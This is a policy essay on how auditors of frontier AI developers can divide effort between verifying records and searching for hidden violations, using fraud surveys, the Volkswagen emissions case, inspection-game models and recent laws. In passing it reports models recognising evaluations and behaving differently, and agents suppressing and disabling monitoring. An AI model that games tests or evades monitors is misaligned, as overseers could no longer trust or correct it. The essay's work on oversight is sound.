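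The survey includes only frauds that somebody discovered and a member investigated and chose to submit, so these figures are not detection rates. ACFE acknowledges that the cases do not represent all occupational fraud. If some kinds of fraud are never discovered, the survey will make tips look more effective than they are. It also leaves out frauds that people never attempted because they feared an audit.

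The 2% also partly reflects what external auditors look for. The median loss was $104,000, which would be immaterial in a large company's accounts. The frauds that external auditors found had a median loss more than three times as large and had typically lasted 18 months, compared with 12 for those revealed by tips.

Most of the cases involve people stealing from their employer. A developer that hides a dangerous model from the public is closer to a company that falsifies its accounts, and financial statement fraud appears in only 6% of cases. In a company-wide deception, the managers who receive an internal tip may themselves be responsible.

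In the survey, victims that used surprise audits had median losses 50% lower than those that did not, and found frauds in half the time. Well-run companies may be more likely to hold surprise audits, so the audits may not explain the whole difference.

Financial auditors also have two advantages over AI auditors. They can judge a company against accounting standards that their profession has debated for decades, and they can often ask an outsider who knows the answer, such as a bank. A cloud provider can confirm how much computing a developer rented, but no comparable outsider can confirm that a model has no tendency to deceive or that a team took its own safety review seriously. Even with their standards and outside sources, financial auditors have never promised to rule out material deception by a company. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors should be able to do so at the highest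 of their four assurance levels, but they say that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

### Cars that recognised the test

American regulators approved new car models largely on the basis of a laboratory test, in which a car ran on rollers through a published pattern of speeds while instruments measured its exhaust. Volkswagen's software used signals such as speed, steering and running time to recognise the test. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road. The law already banned such "defeat devices", but the official test could not detect them because the software made the car comply whenever it was tested this way.

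In 2014, engineers at West Virginia University found that two Volkswagen diesel cars met the American limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but far exceeded it on the road. Working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, they had fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and driven them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made it harder to blame the instruments or to argue that no diesel car could comply.

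The engineers found the fraud without looking for it, because they measured the same emissions under conditions that Volkswagen did not control. Volkswagen spent more than a year offering technical explanations and recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, when regulators would not approve its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the cheating software.

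American regulators then announced additional tests under driving conditions that manufacturers could not predict. The European Union had begun work on road testing before the scandal and required it for new types of car from September 2017.

AI models can recognise tests too. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and a small human comparison group scored 0.92. The result measures what models can recognise when prompted, and they may not make the distinction unprompted during ordinary work. The models tested are more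 than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

A model can recognise a test without cheating on it, but in the earlier work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, the models' behaviour changed with their awareness of being tested. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to deceive regulators, whereas a model might learn to behave better in tests without anyone intending it. Auditors therefore cannot rule out the problem by finding that no engineer meant to deceive them.

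The closest AI equivalent of a road test is to examine what models do in real use, with users' privacy protected, and compare it with their behaviour in evaluations. A large gap would be a warning even if the auditor could not explain it. But a random sample of a model's work can easily miss a rare act of sabotage, whereas a few drives were enough to catch the Volkswagens because they polluted on nearly every trip. Inspectors can also measure nitrogen oxides with an instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. When a model deletes a log file, reviewers may disagree about whether it was tidying up or hiding something.

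### Who should do the inspecting

*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. Eight are American, and the ninth covers large online platforms in the European Union. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe or poorly understood, checks were expensive and information was sensitive. Private auditors tended to do more where there were many products to check and established methods for checking them, as with radio devices.

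On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical AI tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could handle reviews of company governance, most security audits and simpler tests of a model's responses, under public supervision. The researchers give a rough estimate, based on the size of the American industry in 2024, that a jurisdiction as large as the United States might need hundreds of public staff.

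The study describes how governments divide the work but does not measure whether the results are good. It assumes a regime works well when the auditor's characteristics suit the industry's risks. Separate evidence, including a field experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat, India, suggests that private auditors can be too lenient when the company they inspect chooses and pays them.

Public inspectors also missed violations in Iraq and at Volkswagen. The IAEA and the American regulators were independent of those they inspected, but they relied on procedures that the inspected parties knew and could work around. At Volkswagen, a university team with portable instruments found what the regulators had missed. A government agency that took over the most sensitive AI tests would remove the conflict of interest, but it could still miss hidden violations if it ran the same published evaluations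 on the models a developer handed over.

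## Choosing between verification and discovery

An auditor has a fixed budget of hours, so whoever writes the mandate has to divide it between checking registered launches and looking for unregistered ones. A simple model shows what the best division depends on. All its numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured these rates for AI audits.

### How much each mandate would find

A "recorded" violation is one that shows up in the files the developer hands over, such as an approval dated two days after a launch. A "hidden" violation is one that those files omit, whether through concealment or carelessness. In a hypothetical example, an auditor who spends the whole budget on verification detects 80% of recorded violations and 5% of hidden ones. An auditor who spends it all on discovery detects 35% of hidden violations but only 50% of recorded ones, because interviews and invoice comparisons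 leave less time for the files.

If *h* is the share of violations that are hidden, the overall detection rates are:

verification: 0.80(1 − *h*) + 0.05*h* = 0.80 − 0.75*h*

discovery: 0.50(1 − *h*) + 0.35*h* = 0.50 − 0.15*h*

Verification and discovery find equally many violations when 0.30 = 0.60*h*, which means half of violations are hidden (*h* = 0.5). Discovery finds more above that share, and verification finds more below it.

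This counts all violations as equally bad, but people probably try harder to hide the serious ones. If a hidden violation does *w* times as much harm as a recorded one, the two mandates leave the same amount of harm undetected when *h* = 1 ÷ (1 + *w*). If hidden violations are three times as harmful, discovery is better when more than a quarter of violations are hidden.

### What a clean report would mean

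In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 20 have committed a violation, and auditors never raise false alarms. If 40% of violations are hidden, verification catches 10 of the 20 violators. The other 90 developers get clean reports, and 10 of those reports are wrong, so a developer with a clean report still has an 11% chance of being a violator. The same calculation, Bayes' rule, gives the value of a clean search.

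| Share of violations hidden | Detected by verification | Detected by discovery | Chance of a violation after clean verification | Chance of a violation after clean discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 44% | 11% | 12% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 13% | 13% |
| 70% | 27.5% | 39.5% | 15% | 13% |

The differences are surprisingly small. Someone who only wants to know how likely a violation is learns about the same from either mandate.

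The two approaches also differ in the kind of violation they may leave undetected. If 40% of violations are hidden, a developer starts with a 12% chance of a recorded violation and an 8% chance of a hidden one. If verification finds nothing, the chance of a recorded violation falls below 3%, but the chance of a hidden one rises slightly, to 8.4%. This is because the auditor has ruled out many of the recorded violators, so hidden violators make up a larger share of the remaining developers. If discovery finds nothing, the chances are 6.6% for a recorded violation and 5.7% for a hidden one. Discovery is therefore the better choice here for a reader who mainly fears concealment, even though verification leaves a lower total chance of violation.

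### Splitting the budget

The first hours of a search usually find more violations than the last. If each additional hour catches the same fraction of the remaining violations, an auditor who spends a share *x* of the budget on verification and *y* on discovery will miss a fraction 0.20^*x* × 0.50^*y* of recorded violations and 0.95^*x* × 0.65^*y* of hidden ones.

An even split detects 68% of recorded violations and 21% of hidden ones. If half of all violations are hidden, it detects 45% overall, which is better than either mandate alone. If 40% are hidden, it detects almost as many as verification. If 70% are hidden, it detects 36%, four points less than discovery but eight more than verification. An even split is never the worst choice in this model, which matters because nobody knows the hidden share in advance. However, the model doesn't account for a team doing both jobs needing more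 kinds of expertise and more time to learn how the company works.

### When the developer responds to the mandate

So far the hidden share has been a fixed number, but a developer that knows the mandate can change it. Suppose that a violation is worth 10 to the developer, perhaps because it launches a model two weeks early. If the auditor catches the violation, the developer pays a penalty of 50 in fines, lost customers and delays. A developer that cares only about these costs complies if:

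audit probability × detection rate × penalty > gain

If an audit is certain, the expected penalties are:

| | Recorded violation | Hidden violation |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 0.80 × 50 = 40 | 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 |
| Discovery | 0.50 × 50 = 25 | 0.35 × 50 = 17.5 |

Discovery deters both recorded and hidden violations, while verification deters only recorded ones. Under verification, a hidden violation carries an expected penalty of 2.5, much less than the gain of 10. So although verification leaves readers slightly better informed when 40% of violations are hidden, the developer can still profit by breaking its promise and hiding the violation.

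Once developers notice this, verification also becomes less informative. If every violator hides its violation, a clean result lowers the chance of a violation only from 20% to 19%. A reader who still assumes that 40% of violations are hidden will estimate that chance at 11%. Iraq and Wirecard had strong motives to deceive, and both kept the important facts where their inspectors did not ordinarily look.

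Hiding a violation also takes effort, because someone has to delete logs and keep colleagues quiet, which gets harder as more people learn about the violation. Under verification, the developer would gain 7.5 on average from a hidden violation, so hiding it is worthwhile unless the effort outweighs that gain.

Discovery deters hidden violations only if the penalty is large enough. With a penalty of 15, verification still deters recorded violations (0.80 × 15 = 12), while discovery deters neither kind (7.5 and 5.25). Verification might therefore be the better deterrent for a voluntary promise whose breach brings only a few days of bad press. Deterrence also doesn't prevent honest mistakes. The partnerships team that forgot to register six customer builds never weighed a penalty against a gain, so the auditor has to find its mistakes.

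### The inspection game

Game theorists have studied this kind of contest since the early nuclear arms-control talks. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as goods from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. He warned that the inspected party might tamper with the population the inspector samples from, as a developer does when it leaves a model off the register.

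*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats an inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data. This separates inspection games from quality control, where faults occur at random and nobody is trying to hide them (Avenhaus and Krieger, *Inspection Games over Time*, 2020).

The simplest version of the game gives the lowest audit rate that deters a violation. If the developer complies, it gains nothing. If it breaks its promise, it gains 10 and expects to pay the audit rate × the detection rate × 50. The two choices are equally attractive when:

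audit rate = gain ÷ (detection rate × penalty)

By this calculation, deterring recorded violations requires audits in at least 25% of years under verification and 40% under discovery. Deterring hidden violations requires 57% under discovery and 400% under verification, which is impossible. Discovery audits in six randomly chosen years out of ten would therefore deter both kinds of violation, while verification audits would not deter hidden violations even if they took place every year.

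#### Why the auditor should commit to a rate

Suppose instead that the auditor decides each year whether an audit is worthwhile. If the developer always complied, the auditor would not pay for audits, and the developer could then break its promise safely. In the only stable outcome, both sides act unpredictably, and the developer breaks its promise just often enough to make an audit worth its cost. If an audit costs 3, catching a violation is worth 25 to the auditor, and the detection rate is 80%, the developer breaks its promise 15% of the time (3 ÷ (0.80 × 25)).

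The penalty does not appear in that calculation. If a government doubled the penalty to 100, the auditor would halve the audit rate from 25% to 12.5%, and the developer would violate as often as before. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties" and notes that researchers have disputed whether it holds when the game is repeated or has more players.

The auditor can escape the paradox by committing to an audit rate in advance. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) develops this idea, which he traces to Michael Maschler's 1966 work. The inspector announces a rate at or just above the level that deters violations, then uses a random device that the inspected party can check to choose when to inspect. The inspected party then does best by complying. The auditor carries out about as many audits as before, but the violations stop. This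 works only if the auditor cannot cancel audits in response to the developer's good behavior, so the contract should fix the rate.

The parties can also choose the mandate by lottery. Suppose an audit takes place every year, and a draw after the year ends decides whether it will be verification or discovery. If *q* is the chance of discovery, the expected penalty for a hidden violation is 2.5 + 15*q*, which exceeds the gain of 10 when *q* is more than one half. Discovery in slightly more than half of the years would then be enough to deter hidden violations, provided the developer cannot predict which years.

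#### Counting the visits

In Dresher's game, the inspected party can count the inspector's visits. Von Stengel shows that, when the inspector commits to the random schedule, the inspected party obeys the rules while inspections remain and breaks them at every opportunity once they run out. A contract that allows "one unannounced visit a year" could therefore stop deterring violations after a visit in February. Deciding at random each month whether to visit, independently of earlier visits, would avoid this, because a visit in February would not change the chance of another in March. Von Stengel similarly suggests that treaties could set an overall frequency of inspections instead of a number.

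Avenhaus and Krieger work out an example in which the year-end audit always finds any violation and the inspector can make one earlier visit, after the first, second or third quarter. The violator gains more the longer the violation goes undetected. The inspector does best by picking the date at random, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 respectively, which limits a violation to an average of 1.83 quarters before detection. Without the extra visit, it could last all four quarters. A visit fixed at mid-year would limit it to two quarters, so most of the benefit comes from making the extra visit, and only a little from keeping its date unpredictable.

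Auditing more often is a poor substitute for using a method that notices more of the faults. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices 80% of the faults in those 8. The auditor then has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three yearly audits, if the company does not fix it in the meantime. If the auditor noticed only 5% of the faults in the inspected controls, which is the rate here for hidden violations under verification, the chances would be 2% and 6%.

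#### What the game leaves out

These results depend on gains and penalties. Avenhaus and Krieger admit that in their own field, people can often estimate these only roughly or not at all. Developers also differ in how much they would gain from the same hidden violation. Discovery deters a developer that would gain 10, but not a rival that would gain 20. Avenhaus and Krieger recall that IAEA administrators wanted a single technical standard for countries with different incentives. Carl Bennett, an American statistician, said they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

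Incentives also differ within a company. A manager who skips a review may get a promotion while the shareholders pay the fine, so a penalty of 50 for the company deters the manager only if some of it reaches the manager.

### What verification does to promises

An auditor with a verification mandate can fault a developer only for breaking promises it has made. Suppose a developer has a 95% chance of keeping any one promise. Its chance of a perfect record is about 60% if it makes ten precise promises and about 90% if it makes two. A developer that wants good publicity will therefore make few promises, or vague ones.

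The best remedy is to show which promises are missing. An auditor can compare the developer's commitments with a list of subjects written by someone else, such as a regulator or a standards body, and publish the gaps next to the verdict, so that readers can see when a developer has promised little. The comparison is weaker if developers write the list themselves. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers also point out every commitment that needs more exact wording.

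Verification can also do more good than it does in the model. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other industries showing that employees tend to work better when they expect an audit, and that they may tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior managers. Checking declared practices may therefore uncover a few hidden violations, although probably not those that managers are concealing.

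### What discovery does to records and candour

If an auditor can follow any lead, staff may leave fewer written records. An engineer might phone a colleague instead of writing "we used this model before the review" in an email. Homewood and colleagues write that even in ordinary compliance reviews, employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, want to protect their pay, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. The company may also fear that a review will show it knew of a danger and did nothing, which could help prove negligence in court.

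In the model, a violation becomes hidden when people discuss it by phone instead of in writing, and the chance of finding it through discovery falls from 50% to 35%. The developer can counter this by promising to keep certain records, such as a dated approval for every launch. A missing approval is then itself a breach, which the auditor can check for through ordinary verification. Such a promise is better at preserving formal records than at preserving candid emails.

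#### Protection for those who report themselves

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes competition authorities' leniency programmes, which give immunity, or a much smaller fine, to the first cartel member that reports itself and supplies evidence. The United States guarantees amnesty from criminal prosecution to the first company that confesses.

An AI developer that breaks its own promise usually has no co-conspirators who might confess first. It needs another reason to confess early, so the protection should end once the auditor has asked about the matter or an employee has reported it. The reduced penalty should be between 10 and 17.5. Under discovery, a developer with a hidden violation expects to pay 17.5, so it will confess if the reduced penalty is lower than that. But if the reduced penalty is less than the gain of 10, the developer can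 break its promise, confess and still profit.

Under verification, the developer's expected penalty for a hidden violation is only 2.5, so it would confess only if the penalty for confessing were too low to deter the violation. Leniency therefore works only alongside a credible search for hidden violations. Honest mistakes can be treated more leniently, because the developer gained little from them, as long as it reports them promptly and corrects them.

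#### Tips from employees

Employees can report some of the hidden violations that a cheap audit would miss. Suppose there is a 16% chance that an employee reports a hidden violation and the auditor can confirm it. Verification and tips together would then detect about 20% of hidden violations, just enough for a penalty of 50 to deter a violation that gains the developer 10. A good reporting channel might be the cheapest way to improve a verification mandate.

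*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) considers a central office that would investigate tips about AI companies and offer informants payment or protection. Payment may matter most for violations that look minor. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes research in which material rewards influenced people more when the misconduct seemed less serious. An engineer may well see a skipped review as minor, particularly if the model turned out to be harmless.

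### Cost and false accusations

Discovery is harder to budget for than verification because a search team can always interview one more person, while a verification team can stop after 59 records. Even compliance reviews take up senior managers' and lawyers' time, and Homewood and colleagues warn that the fixed costs may be too high for smaller developers. Wider access also creates more chances for a leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The mandate can cap the hours and require the auditor to report how much of the company the search covered.

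False accusations are a more serious problem. Suppose auditors using discovery wrongly accuse 10% of innocent developers. Among the 100 developers above, with 40% of violations hidden, they would correctly accuse about 9 and wrongly accuse 8, so nearly half of their accusations would be wrong. Avenhaus and Krieger note that medical and biological researchers set the false-alarm rate by convention, but argue that inspectors of nuclear material have to weigh the consequences explicitly, because a false alarm can seriously harm both the inspector and the inspected party.

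False accusations weaken deterrence too. A developer that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply, and what matters is the difference between the two risks:

(detection rate − false-accusation rate) × penalty > gain

For hidden violations under discovery, this gives (0.35 − 0.10) × 50 = 12.5, down from 17.5. If the rate of false accusations reached 15%, discovery would no longer deter these violations.

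The auditor can have a second team examine every suspected violation, and give the developer a chance to reply, before anyone calls it a violation. Until then, the auditor can list the matter as an unexplained discrepancy. Suppose this step clears 90% of the innocent developers but also 10% of the guilty ones. Fewer than one accusation in ten would then be wrong, and the expected difference would rise to about 15. Confirmation slightly reduces detection but makes the audit fairer and a stronger deterrent.

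### Which should come first

Homewood and colleagues argue for checking compliance first. Companies can start with a modest review of promises they have already made, using methods familiar to accountants and security auditors. Some developers also judge how much risk is acceptable partly by what their rivals have released, so evidence that rivals keep their promises might reduce the pressure to release untested models.

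Cotra would start with open-ended investigation, because she thinks developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague and incomplete to verify. She also thinks it is hard to confidently limit how large this risk could be even a few months ahead, since AI might suddenly speed up its own development. She wants scientists outside the companies to help decide what counts as safe. They would suffer from a catastrophe but would gain less than company employees from moving fast, so they would probably accept more delay.

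Brundage and colleagues combine verification with discovery. They would have auditors verify a company's claims, but also choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's, and change the audit's scope when problems appear. They recommend higher levels of assurance where companies have strong incentives to cut corners.

Much of this disagreement is about whether developers' promises cover the most important dangers. Checking promises is a good use of money if developers have already promised to do most of what matters, but a poor one if no promise covers the worst dangers. Both may be true of the same company, which can have a testable rule about when employees may use a new model but no reliable way to tell whether the model would undermine the company's controls.

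People also disagree about whether a modest first audit would build the trust and skill that a deeper search needs, or give the company a certificate to point to when someone asks for more scrutiny. There is little evidence on this for AI developers. The safest course is to include some searching for hidden violations in the first contract, because Iraq's inspectors found it hard to use powers that had gone unused for years.

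### A decision table

Nobody can look up a particular developer's hidden share, so the person writing the mandate has to judge it from three things that are easier to see: the clarity of the commitment, the motive to conceal violations, and the auditor's access. A commitment is clear if two auditors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. The motive to conceal is strong if the people who gain from a violation can also alter the records. Access is broad if the auditor can use records that those people do not control.

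| Commitment | Motive to conceal | Harm if missed | Access | Suggested mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Weak | Moderate | Narrow | Verification, with the conclusion limited to listed items |
| Clear | Weak | Severe | Broad | Mostly verification, with a search for missing items |
| Clear | Strong | Moderate | Broad | An even split, with protection for self-reports |
| Clear | Strong | Severe | Broad | Mostly discovery, with verification of the key records |
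| Clear | Strong | Severe | Narrow | Verification and a tip line for now, while negotiating wider access; no conclusion about hidden violations |
| Vague | Weak | Moderate | Either | Rewrite the commitment, then verify it |
| Vague | Either | Severe | Broad | Open-ended risk assessment now, with a clearer commitment for next year |
| Vague | Strong | Severe | Narrow | No audit opinion; publish what the auditor asked for and did not get |

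The last row may seem harsh, but a favourable report on those terms would mislead readers more than silence would.

Anthropic's commitment to wait 14 days before staff can use a new model for research is clear. Researchers might be tempted to start early because the model could speed up their work. If the model is dangerous, early use could do severe harm. According to the table, an auditor who can see the access logs should spend most of the budget looking for early use anywhere in the company and the rest checking the recorded dates. Checking OpenAI's claim that no model attempted subversion during internal use requires a search, whatever anyone's motives are.

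### A mixed mandate with triggers

Suppose the invented developer, with its 400 registered launches and ten missing ones, agrees to pay for 1,000 hours of auditing. The auditor allots 400 hours to verification and 400 to discovery and keeps 200 in reserve. The mandate could read:

> The auditor will test whether each model version on the company's register had a completed safety review before its first practical use in 2026. The auditor will also search for models in use that are not on the register, and for dangers the reviews did not cover. The auditor will use the reserve hours if a trigger in the annex occurs, or if a coin toss after the end of the year comes up heads. The company may not refuse or limit the use of these hours. The auditor will state in the report which triggers occurred and what it did in response.

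The annex would list the triggers.

| Trigger | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| A sampled launch has no review, and the company has no evidence from the time | Checks every launch by the same team |
| Access logs show three or more models that are missing from the register | Compares logs and register across the company and interviews the teams involved |
| More than 25 million chip-hours remain unexplained | Examines each data centre's records month by month |
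| The company fails to supply evidence within ten working days | Looks for the same facts in other teams' or outside firms' records, and reports the delay |
| An employee or customer sends a specific tip | Tests it without revealing that there was a tip |
| A serious incident occurs | Investigates whether a broken promise contributed to it |

Brundage and colleagues likewise want serious incidents and new releases to trigger extra reviews. A trigger should only start an inquiry, because some triggers, such as the chip-hour threshold, will occasionally go off by chance.

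The coin toss is meant to deter violations that set off no trigger. By the formula for split budgets, the auditor detects about 18% of hidden violations in the first 800 hours, which makes the expected penalty 8.8, less than the gain of 10. If the auditor also spends the reserve on discovery, detection rises to 24% and the expected penalty to 12.2. Deciding by coin toss whether to spend it makes the expected penalty about 10.5 on average, just enough to deter. Always spending the reserve would deter more, but it would leave no hours for following up on findings.

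For this developer, the six unregistered customer builds set off the second trigger, and the auditor uses the reserve for the interviews that lead to the research group's three models. The manager who deleted the access logs still goes undetected unless a colleague sends a tip.

A developer that knows the triggers can try to stay below them, for example by leaving only two models off the register. To make this harder, the auditor can give the exact thresholds to the board or a regulator in a sealed annex and tell the staff only what kinds of event count. The developer might also try to use up the reserve by letting the auditor find something trivial in January. To prevent this, the contract should let the auditor charge the developer for more hours, up to a stated limit, if a second trigger occurs after the reserve is used up.

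## What laws and voluntary agreements ask auditors to do

An auditor can use a mixed mandate like this only if the developer agrees to it or a law imposes it. By December 2026, governments and companies had written or proposed several other sets of terms for outside scrutiny of frontier AI. Under most of these terms, outside reviewers check whether a developer follows its declared practices. Public authorities have much clearer powers than private auditors to investigate beyond that.

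| Instrument and status | Who is examined, and against what | How often | Powers over the developer | Who receives the results | Search beyond declared practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord: voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 | Six companies; whether their controls, monitoring and detection work "as intended" | Not stated | None stated | A committee of the company's board | Not mentioned |
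| Illinois SB 315: law, audits from 2028 | Developers with revenue above $500 million; the law's section on safety frameworks | Every year | Access to materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The developer, then the state and the public in redacted form | Partly, because false statements about safety are breaches |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: law, the latter from January 2027 | No audit required | – | – | – | – |
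| California SB 813: proposed in 2025, outcome unconfirmed | Developers that volunteer; safety rules set by a private body | Ongoing | The private body could withdraw its certificate | The private body, which reports to the state | Depends on the body's rules |
| California AB 1405: proposed in 2025, outcome unconfirmed | Auditors, not developers; rules on registration and conduct | – | – | A state agency | No |
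| EU Code of Practice: voluntary, published July 2025 | Signatories' most powerful models; the dangers they pose | For new models, with exceptions | Access that the developer has promised to give | The developer and the European Commission | Yes for dangers, no for broken promises |
| EU AI Act: law, Commission enforcement from August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models; legal duties and large-scale risks | When the Commission decides | Demands for documents, access to models, fines | The Commission | Yes |
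| Federal FRONTIER Act: bill introduced 23 July 2026, no later action known | Large developers, against the bill's duties; the largest also on whether they reduce risk enough | Every year, plus continuous assessment of the largest | For the largest, access to records "at any time" | Federal officials, participating states and, in redacted form, the public | Partly, because assessors of the largest judge adequacy |

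### The White House accord

The accord fills one page, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia each promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
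2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that any problems are fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether all this is "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The third layer is a verification mandate, and the words "as intended" let the company set the criteria. If a company intends to monitor a tenth of its agents' work and does so, its monitoring is operating as intended, and the auditor would not have to ask whether a tenth is enough.

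Under a more demanding reading, an auditor could look for intrusions and treat any as a sign that the controls had failed, since the controls are meant to stop models from hacking. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions OpenAI's report in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An auditor who tried to defeat the monitoring would have had a better chance of finding this problem than one who checked only that it was switched on. The accord is consistent with both approaches, so each company can decide which to use in its contract with the auditor.

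The accord also doesn't specify how often the outside assessment should happen, so a company could arguably satisfy it with just one. An analysis in the National Law Review lists other omissions, including auditors' qualifications, standards of independence, testing methods and any duty to publish results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it provides no penalties and no federal agency supervises compliance.

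Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, transparent methods and independent checks on the quality of their work. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules about who may do this work would probably bring her firm business. But her argument doesn't depend on that interest, because a customer comparing two favourable reports needs to know whether the auditors examined the same things.

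The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends the accord's flexibility. It argues that companies can adapt their controls as AI changes, and that letting them choose their own auditors avoids the common problems of government licensing. It also suggests that the promises may have some legal force because they are public, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, might punish a company that broke them. But Cato also asks who would decide whether controls were "robust", and whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action. "Robust", like "adequate" in a safety framework, is open to interpretation, so the FTC would find it easier to prove that a company had hired no auditor than that its controls were not robust.

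Cato's argument is strongest for testing methods, because a test written into law in 2026 might be useless against the models of 2028. It is weaker for the other omissions, because a requirement to assess every year, state what the auditor examined and name the assessors would not become outdated when the models changed. The accord allows for such rules, since the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and acknowledged that turning the four layers into law may make sense.

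### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois had already gone further when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it is the only state that requires an independent audit of large frontier developers. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a large frontier developer as one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

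Each large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reviews its safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house, and manages the risk that a model will get around human oversight. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail.

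So the audit is mostly a compliance review. A developer with a weak framework could pass every year by keeping its modest promises. The assessment of internal controls might expose some of the weakness, but the auditor has no explicit duty to judge whether the framework's thresholds are safe.

The law does give auditors one good reason to look beyond the files. The section they have to check forbids a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer publishes that it reviews every model before extensive internal use, the auditor has to find out whether the register is complete to test that statement. But the law doesn't spell out this step, and an auditor who wants to finish quickly could treat the developer's signed assurance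 as sufficient.

The law also limits the audit to "the requirements of this Section", meaning the section on frameworks, though Skadden describes the audit as covering the law's obligations in general. The duty to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours is in the next section. So an auditor could find that a developer had substantially complied even though it had concealed an incident from the state, unless the concealment also violated the developer's framework or made one of its public statements misleading.

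Even an honest developer might not have to report an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts without physical harm, but only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether an incident meets these conditions, so an auditor should ask for the developer's whole incident log, not just the incidents it reported.

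Auditors are entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer publishes under the law. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require auditors to read documents on its premises. The access clause does not expressly mention interviews, tests of models or unannounced visits. An auditor who needs to interview an engineer or search the access logs would have to argue that "materials" includes this, or have it written into the contract.

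#### Objections and penalties

The law's critics disliked how much it leaves to the auditor's judgement. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, who said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Amendments then clarified who could conduct an audit and what it should include, and Curran later co-sponsored the bill. TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The complaint is partly right, although TechNet's members have an interest in fewer duties. The law does not define "substantially" or "material", so two auditors could interpret them differently.

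According to Carahsoft, a reseller of software to governments, penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can enforce them. By the deterrence formula for inspection games, a $1 million penalty deters violations worth up to $1 million if detection is certain. If audits detect only 5% of hidden violations, the illustrative rate for pure verification, the same penalty deters only violations worth less than $50,000. Releasing a frontier model two weeks early could be worth far more than that. Damage to the company's reputation would probably matter more than the fine.

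### California and New York

Like the Illinois law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. But neither requires an outside audit to confirm what developers disclose, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes. Either state can still investigate a disclosure it suspects is false.

California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would let the state designate private bodies to set safety rules and certify developers that volunteer to follow them. A certified developer would gain some protection against lawsuits over injuries its models caused. The private body would have to keep monitoring the developer and could withdraw the certificate. The prospect of losing this protection gives the developer a motive to cooperate, but if a certificate is wrongly granted, an injured person might find it harder to win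 damages.

AB 1405 would require auditors to register with a state agency before carrying out certain AI audits, and would let the public report misconduct by auditors. It would not require any frontier developer to be audited. California's legislature had until 31 August 2026 to pass bills from that session. The outcome of these two bills is unconfirmed, so readers would need to check the official record before relying on them.

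### The European Union

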